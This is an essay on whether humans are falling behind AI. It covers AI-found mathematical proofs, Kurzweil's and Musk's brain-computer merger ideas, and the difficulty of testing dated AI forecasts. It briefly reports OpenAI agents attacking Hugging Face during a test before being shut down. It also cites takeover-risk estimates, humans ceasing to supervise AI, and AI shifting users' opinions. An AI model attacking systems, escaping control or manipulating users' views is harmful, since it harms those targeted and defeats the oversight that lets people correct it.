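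Machine proofs can also be closer to human mathematics than they look. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) discusses an earlier result on the zeta function that Claude found in the summer, which experts called "horrendous" to read, and whether matching such proofs with the most similar human arguments could make them easier to understand. This may well work in some cases. When mathematicians studied OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, they found many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that the proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with". His first impression of Alpöge's proof was that it used something "completely different", which would make it a harder test of the matching approach.

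In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", a move that the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol and that many commentators thought looked like a mistake. Players can study such a move by setting up the position again, trying other replies and seeing who wins. They can learn from the machine this way, as chess players do, without getting good enough to beat it. So Yates may be right that AI has overtaken humans at mathematics, but people may still come to understand what it has done.

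### Finance has no theorem to check

Unlike cows, the mathematicians were able to commission checks of a proof they couldn't follow, and within a week they had a much shorter version and a partial explanation. This counts against Harari's third premise, at least in mathematics.

Mathematics is a favourable case, though. The question was 167 years old and could be stated in one line. Nothing bad happened while people waited for the checks, and nobody had to use the result in the meantime. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a proof, can require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance, but a central bank in the middle of a crash can't wait that long.

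It is also unclear what a proof checker should be asked to prove about a financial system. Proofs of some narrow properties would be useful. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that software works as intended, and someone could in principle have proved that Knight Capital's program always stopped when it had filled an order. But the proof would have assumed that all eight servers were running the new code, and one of them wasn't. It is much harder to prove that a product won't contribute to a crash, because this requires a model of how people and other programs will behave, and even a valid proof offers no protection if that model is wrong.

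A remark by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a better argument for Harari than the one about cows. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his view that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". It is easy to test whether a product makes money, but it may take years to find out whether it makes the whole system more fragile. AI could therefore get good at designing profitable products long before any human or machine gets good at judging whether they are safe.

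People would still have to allow those products. A regulator can refuse to license any product that its sellers can't explain. Refusing does little harm before the economy depends on such products, but afterwards it could cause the crash it was meant to prevent. Harari's forecast thus depends a great deal on whether governments act early, which is more a question about politics than about the capacity of the human brain.

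### A delay or a permanent limit

Some short theorems have only proofs that are too long for any human to read. This follows from work in the 1930s by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who showed that no computer program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. If a program could calculate from the length of a statement how long its shortest proof might be, it could decide whether the statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length. So no program can calculate that length for every statement.

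AI can't read or write proofs of unlimited length either. A theorem would be permanently out of reach for people but not for AI only if its shortest proof were too long for people but short enough for AI. On 20 November the Riemann hypothesis might have been such a theorem. Five days later this was much less likely, because a group of people can read 76,000 lines. Other theorems may still be out of reach in this way. A proof that people can read could also contain an idea that none of them ever really grasps, although two weeks is far too short a time to tell.

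People could also fall further and further behind without meeting any result that they are unable to understand. Suppose AI produces *r* important results a month and mathematicians can properly understand only *u* of them, taking them in order. After *t* months, the backlog is (*r* − *u*)*t* results, and the newest one has to wait

(r/u − 1) × t

months for its turn. If AI produces three times as many results as people can absorb, the wait is two years after the first year and ten years after the fifth. Every single result is only delayed, but the delay keeps growing.

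Nobody has measured *r* or *u* for mathematics. Hindustan Times reports that AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, and that academics are scrambling to work out how. That suggests the backlog is growing at the moment. But AI can also raise *u*. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard began formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with a grant for several years of work. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Claude completed the project in eleven days. This only checked the proof, and it produced some fourteen million lines that people may now want to shorten. Sernau's rewriting and the Zagreb text are more promising, because they were attempts to make an AI result easier for people to understand.

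Mathematicians don't have to study results in order, either. They can study the few that matter most and rely on computer checks for the rest, much as engineers use theorems whose proofs they have never read. This works as long as people can tell which results matter. If they had to rely on AI for that too, they could still understand any result they studied, but AI would be choosing which ones to study.

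## Whether a human with machine help counts

Luke Sernau and the team in Zagreb both used AI to make the proof of the Riemann hypothesis readable. People went a long way towards catching up with the proof within two weeks if that help counts as part of the human effort, but they may be nearly as far behind as when they started if it doesn't.

To predict anything, a dated claim has to specify how much help people may have. If "humans" means unaided people, the claim is already true in many fields, and in arithmetic it was true long before Kurzweil wrote his book. If it means people with any AI tool they like, their performance improves whenever AI does. A person can always match the AI by copying its answer, so people might never fall behind in performance, however little they understand.

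### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil partly specifies whether a human with machine help counts. He predicts that only "unenhanced" people will fall behind, because he expects the rest to merge with their machines. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) says that around 2030 tiny robots called nanobots will travel through the bloodstream into the brain, where they will communicate with neurons and add fast wireless connections to the brain's 100 trillion slow ones. Nanobots are less prominent in his 2024 book, where he expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. AI would then be "an extension of ourselves" and no longer a competitor. He told Science Friday that the limited size of the brain keeps people from getting smarter, a limit that the cloud would remove.

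He predicts that the nonbiological part of a merged mind will at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and that by 2045 people will have extended their minds many millions of times over. On these figures, the brain would supply less than a thousandth of the person's capacity in the 2030s and less than a millionth by 2045. It isn't clear whether this would count as a human keeping pace with AI or as an AI with a small human component.

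In 2006 Kurzweil argued that nonbiological intelligence "should still be considered human", because it comes from human civilization and will be based partly on the human brain. This argument proves too much, because if all AI is human, humans can't fall behind AI in any year, and an AI that ignored everybody's wishes would count as a human success. The same article says that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled".

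A better defence is to judge by control instead of capacity. The captain of a ship supplies almost none of the power that moves it but still decides where it goes. Similarly, the merged person might count as human if the biological part stayed in charge. Kurzweil mostly assumes that it would, rather than arguing for it.

Kurzweil also tends to write as if everyone will merge with machines. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* criticises him for showing little suspicion of the governments and rich individuals who would pay for the technology and might use it to entrench their power. He expects the technology to spread widely, as smartphones did. If it doesn't, only a few people will keep pace, and it will be misleading to call either them or the rest "humanity".

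### Musk's argument for a faster link

Elon Musk's company Neuralink implants electrodes in the brain so that people with paralysis can control computers. In an August 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said that the company's long-term purpose is to improve the "symbiosis" of humans and AI. He argued that people communicate at a few bits per second and AI might do so at terabits per second, so even a friendly AI would get bored waiting for them. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying of the AI's experience, "It's like talking to a tree." He proposed a faster link between brain and computer, and suggested that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in five years.

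The argument requires only that people slow the AI down, as they already do when they review its code. It works even if an AI never gets bored.

The best measured implants are still slower than ordinary speech. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of the field, gives a record of 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink reported 40 words a minute in January 2026 from participants who imagined moving their fingers on a keyboard, and said it was aiming for 140. In October it announced 75 words a minute with 5.8 per cent of words wrong, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). That figure comes from one participant in their first week. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026)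 reports that Neuralink has published no peer-reviewed paper on the result and hasn't said what the test involved.

The most useful evidence comes from a slower system, described in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). Its user was a man with ALS, which had left him paralysed and barely able to speak. When he tried to speak, 256 electrodes recorded activity in the part of his brain that controls speech, and software converted it into text. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job.

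| Method | Words per minute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | Comparison figure in the review |
| Neuralink, imagined typing | 40 | Company figure, January 2026 |
| Speech implant at home | 56 | Card and colleagues, average in daily use |
| Neuralink, speech | 75 | Company figure, one participant |
| Speech implant, small vocabulary | 78 | Record in the review |
| Natural conversation | 160 | Comparison figure in the review |

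Implants do better with a cursor. Tesla North reports Neuralink's claim that several participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second at which other people use a mouse, though the man in the home study reached only 2.9. So an implant may already be as good as a hand for some purposes. That is a great benefit to someone who can't use their hands, but hands are still far slower than DeepSeek's model, which writes about 3,500 words a minute.

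On 30 October 2026 Musk wrote that the output of Neuralink's implant "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". At 1.3 bits per letter, 75 words a minute is about 8 bits per second. The rate would have to double every two months from there to reach a megabit per second by August 2029.

His dates also conflict with each other. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink could consider implants for healthy people once thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk. In January 2026, Neuralink had 21 users. If AI can do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, as he predicts, almost nobody will have an implant by then.

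### Whether output is the bottleneck

The man in the home study produced 1,960,163 words. At his average speed, that takes 583 hours, or about 15 per cent of the 3,800 hours the system was running. A link ten times as fast would have saved him at most 525 hours. He spent some of the remaining time using the cursor, and presumably much of it listening, reading and thinking. This is only one man, and a faster link might have changed his habits, but the speed of the implant didn't limit him for most of the time the system was running.

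Musk says people average less than one bit per second over a whole day. By the same conversion, the man averaged about 0.3 on days he used the system. People's average is low mainly because they spend most of the day not saying anything, but Musk takes it as a reason to speed up the link.

People also need to take in what AI produces, and faster human output doesn't help with that. Musk acknowledges that the listener would need an implant too, but he doesn't show that an implant would make anyone understand faster. Understanding is probably limited by how fast people process language.

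mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, makes a more general version of this objection. Bonobos and humans have similar eyes, ears and hands, so information enters and leaves their brains at about the same rate. Humans think better because their brains are organised differently, and "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". This is a strong argument against Musk. It does less damage to Kurzweil, who wants to add something like extra layers of brain. mdserruya thinks real enhancement would take a parallel system that develops alongside the brain, which isn't far from Kurzweil's proposal.

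Musk could reply that a person, unlike a bonobo, can give an AI instructions. That is true, but instructions are short. Neuralink's engineers recently built a feature that lets a patient use the implant to start an agent running Grok, Musk's AI model. One sentence might start hours of work, so sending it in a thousandth of a second would save very little time. Musk even sees some benefit in a slow link, because it forces people to work out what is essential before they say it.

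### Otto's notebook

Musk says that people with phones and laptops are already cyborgs. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a more careful argument of this kind in 1998. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down anything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that it is part of his mind. They count it partly because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs, and trusts what it says.

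"The Extended Mind" argues that a process counts as thinking if people would call it thinking had it happened inside a head. This principle isn't limited to storing facts, so it seems to cover a tool that reasons. But Otto wrote the notebook entries himself and chose to go to the museum. He would contribute little beyond making the trip if an AI chose the museum, planned the visit and told him afterwards what the paintings meant.

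The requirement of trust also creates a problem, because the more readily Otto accepts the AI's output, the stronger the case for counting it as part of his mind, but the less he checks it. An extended mind could therefore match AI in performance while the person in it no longer supervised the AI at all.

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, sets stricter conditions for an AI to be part of someone's thinking:

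- **Adaptation in both directions.** The AI learns how this particular person makes decisions, and the person comes to depend on this particular AI, over at least six months.
- **Equivalence.** The AI does what the person's own mind did, well enough that judges can't tell their work apart, and it can also handle new cases.
- **Causal coupling.** The AI takes part in the person's actual decisions, for instance by sending emails whose consequences come back to them.

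The second condition excludes many of the cases that dated claims are about, because an AI that reasons much better than its user isn't doing what the user's mind did. For example, judges could easily distinguish Claude's 17 million lines of Lean from anything Levent Alpöge would have written alone.

Zhao also describes companies that build agents from an employee's messages and past decisions to answer colleagues on the employee's behalf. Zhao expects that, with enough data, such agents will become part of how the employee thinks. But if the employee retired and the agent carried on as before, it would be odd to say that the retired employee was still keeping pace.

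### Who sets the goal, who catches errors, and who could leave

For a claim about a given year, it may be more useful to ask what the person contributes than where their mind ends and the machine begins. Three tests cover most of that contribution: whether the person sets the goal, whether they can detect an error, and whether the result gets worse without them.

| Case | Sets the goal | Can detect an error | Result without the person |
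|---|---|---|---|
| Man with the speech implant | He does | He can, since he knows what he meant | Nothing to say |
| Alpöge and Claude | Alpöge | Lean, for the steps of the proof | Unclear |
| Reviewer who approves AI code without comment | Usually someone else | Possibly the reviewer, possibly an AI review | Perhaps the same |

The easiest test to pass is whether the human sets the goal. Musk thinks people might remain useful to AI as a "source of will". In his account, the brain's cortex, which does the thinking, is much smarter than the limbic system, which produces basic desires, but the cortex works mostly to satisfy those desires. AI could serve people in the same way. But the cortex can't separate from the limbic system because they share a body, and nothing comparable ties an AI to its user.

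Using AI can also change people's goals. Zhao cites research by Jakesch and colleagues in which working with an AI model moved people's stated opinions towards those in the model's output, and the change lasted after they stopped. If AI influences what people want, the instructions they give it are weaker evidence that the goals are their own.

A restaurant customer sets the goal and can send back a burnt steak, but nobody would say she keeps pace with the chef. She passes the first test and part of the second, which may be enough for supervision. The third test matters most for performance. It removes the person to see whether the AI can do the work without them. Zhao also has a removal test, but it removes the AI to see whether the person depends on it.

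### When a person improves on AI

It is easy to show that a person does better with AI than without it. To pass the third test, the two together also have to do better than the AI alone. Suppose an AI gets a share *a* of its answers right. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. Together they are right in a share

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

of cases, which is better than the AI alone only if

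f < d(1 − a)/a.

If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes improves the results as long as she changes fewer than 5.6 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5 per cent. A reviewer who spoils 2 per cent of the right answers therefore goes from useful to harmful as the AI improves, even though her own skill hasn't changed. She could spoil fewer by overruling the AI only when she is very sure, but then she would probably catch fewer of its mistakes.

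Human knowledge can still add a lot. Zhao cites SkillsBench, a set of 84 tasks on which written guidance from experts raised agents' completion rates by 16 to 23 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5, a model now about a year old, completed 22 per cent of the tasks without the guidance and 45.3 per cent with it. But once the experts have written the guidance, anyone can run the agent without them, and a later model may not need the guidance.

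Chess has the longest record of teams of humans and computers. In 1998, a year after a computer defeated him, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a program. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and programs, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at managing their programs, a skill that for a time mattered more than chess ability.

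That advantage shrank as the programs improved, but there is no agreed date for its end. A date would be hard to establish because the best programs draw most of their games against each other. If nine games in ten are draws and a person's help raises the average score from 50 to 51 per cent, it takes about 1,000 games to distinguish the help from luck. People may have stopped contributing years before anyone could have shown it, or they may still contribute a tiny amount.

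### One claim and three baselines

Someone might claim that by the end of 2029 experts will find fewer errors in software than the best AI does alone. The following results are invented, for a test with 100 planted errors.

| Contestant | Found in 2026 | Found in 2029 | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI alone | 60 | 90 | |
| Unaided expert | 40 | 40 | True, but already true in 2026 |
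| Expert with the tools of 2026 | 70 | 70 | True, and newly so |
| Expert with the tools of the current year | 70 | 92 | Too close to call |

The third verdict is uncertain because a lead of two errors in 100 could easily be luck. All three verdicts come from the same test and the same AI, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about the claim.

The unaided baseline is useful when people can't rely on their tools. For example, if the AI helping an expert check some code is a copy of the one that wrote it, it may miss the same errors. Limiting people to the tools of 2026 gives a clear prediction, but mostly measures how much AI has improved since then, because hardly anyone will be using three-year-old tools in 2029. It may also be impractical, since a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. Letting people use the tools of the target year is closest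 to how they will really work, and is probably the fairest choice for most claims about supervision, as long as the test is also run without the person.

Kurzweil's claim could refer to either of two of these baselines. A scientist who has no implant but uses the best AI assistants available in 2045 is "unenhanced" if enhancement has to happen inside the skull. Kurzweil expects computing to be "deeply integrated into the environment, our bodies and brains", which makes the line hard to draw. If "unenhanced" means without any AI at all, his prediction is very likely to come true, probably well before 2045. If it only means without an implant, he is predicting that people with an AI in their brains will be able to follow progress they couldn't follow using the same AI on a computer. The evidence from implants so far gives little reason to expect that.

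## Why dated claims are hard to refute

Kurzweil's claim names a year, but the two readings of "unenhanced" make it hard to say what would prove him wrong in 2045. If scientists without implants can comfortably follow progress with AI assistants, a defender could say that he meant people without any AI. If they can't follow it even with assistants, he was right on either reading.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to be *falsifiable*, which means that some possible observation could refute it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it, but "There is a black swan somewhere" isn't, because however many lakes people search, the swan could be on the next one. Popper offered this as a way of telling science apart from everything else. He didn't think that being unfalsifiable made a statement meaningless or false.

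Predictions about falling behind AI differ in the same way.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans will some day fall behind AI | Nothing | Humans falling behind |
| Humans will fall behind AI by the end of 2045 | Reaching 2046 without falling behind | Humans falling behind by then |
| Humans will never fall behind AI | Humans falling behind | Nothing |

A claim that gives a year can be refuted, but only if people can observe whether they have fallen behind. Vinge gave earliest and latest years for his forecast, so it can be proved wrong if people agree on what counts as superhuman intelligence.

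*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes a prediction as something that "constrains our expectation of the future". Its example of a prediction that needs no further clarification is Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The paper contrasts this forecast with a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which predicts an "Omega point" in 2040 but leaves readers to work out what counts as one.

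### Undefined thresholds

In early January 2026 Musk said that "we have entered the technological singularity", according to LaPresse (2026). On 2 February, Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, reported that Musk saw the network as the beginning of the singularity. The two remarks are compatible, since both place us at its start. But Musk didn't say in either remark what we would have seen if the singularity hadn't started.

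Musk offered a criterion in January when he called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". A black hole's event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. According to general relativity, an astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing when crossing it, and would find out only by trying to leave. If the comparison holds, humanity would find out whether it has passed a point of no return with AI by trying to stop AI, which no government has seriously tried to do.

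Even careful writers mean different things by a "timeline". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six events whose arrival people are trying to date:

- AI with some particular capability exists.
- AI has some effect on the physical world.
- Human decisions can no longer change the outcome.
- AI has taken over AI research, with people out of the loop.
- AI is visibly in charge.
- Everyone is dead.

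These events could be years apart. Mowshowitz concedes that several would happen gradually, but adds, "Dead, on the other hand, is dead." Human extinction is therefore the event with the clearest threshold, but nobody would be left to check whether the prediction was right.

### Which humans, and in which fields

ForkLog reports Musk's view that AI could surpass human capabilities as early as 2026, but this doesn't specify which humans he means. *The Singularity Roadmap* (2026) reports a more specific claim he made at the World Economic Forum in Davos, that AI would surpass any single human being by the end of the year.

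A claim that AI will surpass "any single human" by a given year has two readings. It could mean that AI will beat every individual on a test covering all fields. An AI that was fairly good at everything could do that, because nobody knows law, chemistry, Portuguese and tax accounting all at once. Or it could mean that AI will beat the best lawyer at law and the best chemist at chemistry, in which case one chemist who did better than the AI would refute it. Neither reading specifies whether the people being compared with AI may use AI themselves.

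News reports differ on what Sam Altman forecast for 2030. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* reports that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence across most fields, while Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* says all fields. If AI in 2030 is still worse than people at teaching five-year-olds to read, the second version is false, but the first could still be true. Testing the first version also requires a list of fields, and the result can depend on how that list is drawn up, since medicine could count as one field or forty.

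### A coin toss and a condition

Jurkovic compared the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity by the end of 2030 to "a coin toss". If people are still in charge on 1 January 2031, he can say that he gave this even odds. That outcome would be weak evidence against his estimate, because a 1 per cent risk makes it only about twice as likely as a 50 per cent risk does.

A single event can't refute a probability between 0 and 1, but many such forecasts together can show that a forecaster's judgement is poor. If someone gives 50 per cent to each of twenty unrelated events, and those probabilities are right, the chance that none of the events happens is about one in a million. This test works only for people who state numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, writes that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but adds, "We also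 might not", which is honest but rules out nothing. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he is more precise, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

Jurkovic's forecast is also conditional, applying only "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development". Armstrong and Sotala count "if A, then B" as a valid prediction, and much of science has this form. For example, water boils at 100°C if the air pressure is normal for sea level, and anyone who doubts this can set the pressure and heat some water. But if a slowdown happens, nobody can rerun 2026 to 2030 without it to test the forecast.

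AI companies did slow down on purpose in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Meta delayed Muse. It is less clear that the slowdown was substantial. Mowshowitz reports that by 19 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, and METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In a letter published a week later, Jurkovic still wrote as if a slowdown had yet to happen, so he presumably thought the pauses were too small to count.

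A larger pause would make the forecast hard to refute. Suppose the companies stop training new models for six months in 2028. If people are still in charge in 2031, Jurkovic's defenders could say that the pause was substantial, so the forecast never applied. If AI has taken over, they could say that the pause was too short to count, so he was right. To prevent this, a forecaster has to define the slowdown in advance, for example as a year in which no company trains a model with more computing power than the previous record.

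A forecaster can also remove the condition by giving three probabilities. If *S* is a slowdown and *E* is the event, then

P(E) = P(E | no S) × P(no S) + P(E | S) × P(S).

A forecaster might put the risk at 50 per cent without a slowdown and 10 per cent with one. If the forecaster also gives a slowdown a 40 per cent chance, the overall risk is 34 per cent, and that estimate applies whether or not the companies slow down. The chance of a slowdown is worth estimating because some people in the industry are asking for one. In early December, Mowshowitz reported that Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI development, which set out what legislation should include and what Anthropic had already done on its own.

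### Predictions that change what they predict

Popper called any influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". A prediction can be *self-defeating*, as when a radio station forecasts a traffic jam on the motorway and the jam never forms because drivers take other roads. It can also be *self-fulfilling*, as in the Greek story that gave the effect its name. Oedipus's father hears a prophecy that his son will kill him and abandons the baby, who grows up without knowing his father and kills him by mistake.

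Faisal reports that Jurkovic called his letter "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". A warning succeeds if people act on it and the disaster doesn't happen. If there has been no disaster by 2031, that alone won't show whether the warning was good or a false alarm, but other evidence might. If engineers close a bridge and find a crack through a main beam, they were right to close it even though it never fell. Similarly, records of AI systems trying to seize control and being stopped would support Jurkovic's warning.

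Forecasts about AI can also help bring about what they predict, because people who hear that a technology is coming may pay to build it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes investors organising around the idea that AI will soon improve itself. Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue this, and another start-up, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system on its own AI first.

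A forecast can still be accurate when publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose that publishing a probability *p* frightens people into taking precautions, so that the real risk becomes 0.8 − 0.6*p*. A forecaster who publishes 80 per cent lowers the risk to 32 per cent and looks like an alarmist. One who publishes 32 per cent leaves it at about 61 per cent and looks complacent. A forecast of 50 per cent is accurate, because publishing it makes the risk 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows the formula, so a forecaster has to guess how seriously people will take the forecast.

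### Dates that move

In 2024, Musk predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, by 2025. When 2025 ended without it, he changed the date to 2026. This account comes from Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site that is very critical of him.

Each of these forecasts could be refuted. The general expectation that AGI is about a year away has survived, and a single year without AGI would not refute it. Musk has also changed the event he is predicting. At the start of 2026 he declared it "the year of the Singularity", and at the end of August he predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Readers would have to decide whether these are the same prediction before they could tell whether his date has slipped.

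It is reasonable to change a date in response to new evidence, as the AI Futures Project did when it moved its dates much earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Ignoring the evidence would be worse. It matters more whether readers can still check the old forecast. The AI Futures Project publishes its changes as separate updates, so readers can compare them and count the misses. Popper thought that followers of Marx did the opposite. He complained that when the theory's testable predictions failed, they reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. On this view, whether a claim is falsifiable depends partly on how its defenders behave.

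Popper also thought that people who foretell history run little risk of being found out, because they can always retreat to less sweeping claims. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, quotes Popper's remark that "the boundaries between these and augury are fluid" and applies it to Kurzweil and other futurists. It fits some of them better than others. Kurzweil deserves some credit for keeping 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999, which lets people check his prediction.

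### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Altman said this on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026, days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. He added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Musk agreed, writing that "AI is already superhuman at many things" and "We are in the Singularity", as quoted by Axios. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, replied that "we just are not actually there yet". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he also complained that, as far as he knew, none of the company leaders had defined "singularity".

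News outlets gave their own definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. Mint describes it as AI overtaking human intelligence and then improving at a rate that people find difficult to predict or control, which is a much stricter criterion. The people in the dispute seem to have had at least four criteria in mind.

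| Speaker | Apparent criterion | Met in summer 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | AI is advancing along an exponential curve, with no single tipping point | Yes, in his view |
| Musk | AI is superhuman at many things | Yes, in his view |
| Brian Jackson, research director at Info-Tech Research Group | AI escapes control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself | No; at most the escape |
| Marcus, following Good | AI far surpasses every human at every intellectual task | No |

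Musk's criterion is easy to meet, since computers have been superhuman at many things for decades. Marcus's is extremely hard to meet. It uses ten tasks, taken from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. Marcus counted "no more than two" that current AI could do. Anyone can check his count by going through the tasks, which makes his criterion the most testable of the four. But even if current AI could do none of the tasks, that wouldn't refute Altman, who claims only that the change is under way.

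The disagreement is also about facts. Marcus also considered a definition on which technology grows beyond human control, and answered that "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to". Musk was replying to a post that listed the Hugging Face attack among recent advances. Marcus doesn't count the attack, because a person at OpenAI started the test and, he says, the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented it. OpenAI could investigate the claim about safeguards by repeating the test with them on, in a properly sealed environment. Jackson points out that OpenAI was able to shut the agents down, which counts against a complete loss of control.

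The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that Altman thinks there was no single defining moment for the singularity. Marcus also doubts that there will be "a single magic moment", but he doubts that anything worth calling a singularity will happen, while Altman considers the gradual change to be the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez sees the danger that, under Altman's version, each new AI capability may count as another sign that the transformation has come.

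A gradual change can still be tested if someone says what its stages are. Altman did this in a June 2025 blog post that also declared humanity "past the event horizon". He wrote that AI would produce new scientific insights by 2026 and that robots doing physical work would be commonplace by 2027. The mathematical proofs of 2026 satisfy the first prediction on most readings. If such robots are still rare at the end of 2027, that will count against his account of the change.

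Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that people are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Marcus calls this "safer", and it is, partly because it doesn't specify when the singularity will arrive.

### Could people tell?

Suppose an AI produces a theory of economics that no human can follow. It could be profound or rubbish, and people can't tell which by reading it. If only someone who understands a theory can judge it, no human could confirm that AI had gone beyond human understanding.

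People can often judge results that they don't understand. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can't explain a grandmaster's moves, but can see whose king is in checkmate. A judge can score an auditor on planted errors using only the list of errors, and anyone with a calendar can tell whether a deadline was missed. So people can usually detect failures of speed and performance, and many failures of supervision, without understanding the work itself.

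Understanding also has effects that other people can observe. Somebody who understands a system can usually predict what it will do in a new case and can tell a true explanation from a false one. If the AI's theory predicted inflation far better than economists did for ten years, and the economists could never work out its predictions in advance, they would have good reason to believe that the theory captured something they were missing.

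Armstrong and Sotala find a similar test in Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?". Nagel argues that humans can never know what a bat's experience is like. Armstrong and Sotala take this to imply that if a bat became intelligent enough to talk to people, the conversation would at some point reach an impasse. People could notice the impasse without knowing what they were missing.

People might reach an impasse with an AI because it explains itself badly, because they give up too soon, or because there is nothing to understand. Observers who saw only the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof could have concluded that it was beyond human reach, five days before a much shorter version appeared. When errors haven't been planted deliberately, reviewers who find none can't tell whether the work is perfect or they missed something. Some subjects also lack a quick, decisive test. People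 disagree about what a good argument in moral philosophy looks like, and a pension reform may take forty years to fail.

Harari's comparison with cows makes his claim especially hard to refute, because people in that position might not know they were in it. If so, people in 2046 who felt perfectly in control would still fit his prediction, and nothing they observed could refute it.

People can get around this by keeping records. A banking regulator could write down today which questions about the financial system she can answer, such as who loses money if a certain bank fails, and how she checked her answers. Her successor could try similar questions in 2046. If he couldn't answer them without taking an AI's word for it, he would know that regulators had lost an ability they once had.

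### Popper's argument against predicting knowledge

Popper also gave a reason to think that some predictions about history are impossible, however clearly people word them. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared as a book in 1957, he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
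3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods.

Popper used *historicism* to mean the belief that history follows laws or trends that let people predict its future. Perone thinks Kurzweil's exponential laws of technology are a new form of historicism. Perone objects only to presenting the predictions as science, not to the predictions themselves.

The second premise rests on the idea that predicting a discovery in full detail means making it. Anyone who could have written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2020 would have had the proof in 2020. So nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Popper applied this to calculating machines as well as people, which means that an AI doing research can't predict its own results either.

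This rules out predicting the content of future knowledge, but not always how fast it will grow. A crossword enthusiast can predict that she will finish about five puzzles next week without knowing any of the answers. People who extrapolated METR's time horizon in early 2026 likewise didn't need to know which training methods the companies would invent by September, and the four-month doubling time turned out to be roughly right. Popper allowed for such modest predictions, as long as people remembered that a trend, unlike a law, depends on conditions and may stop when they change.

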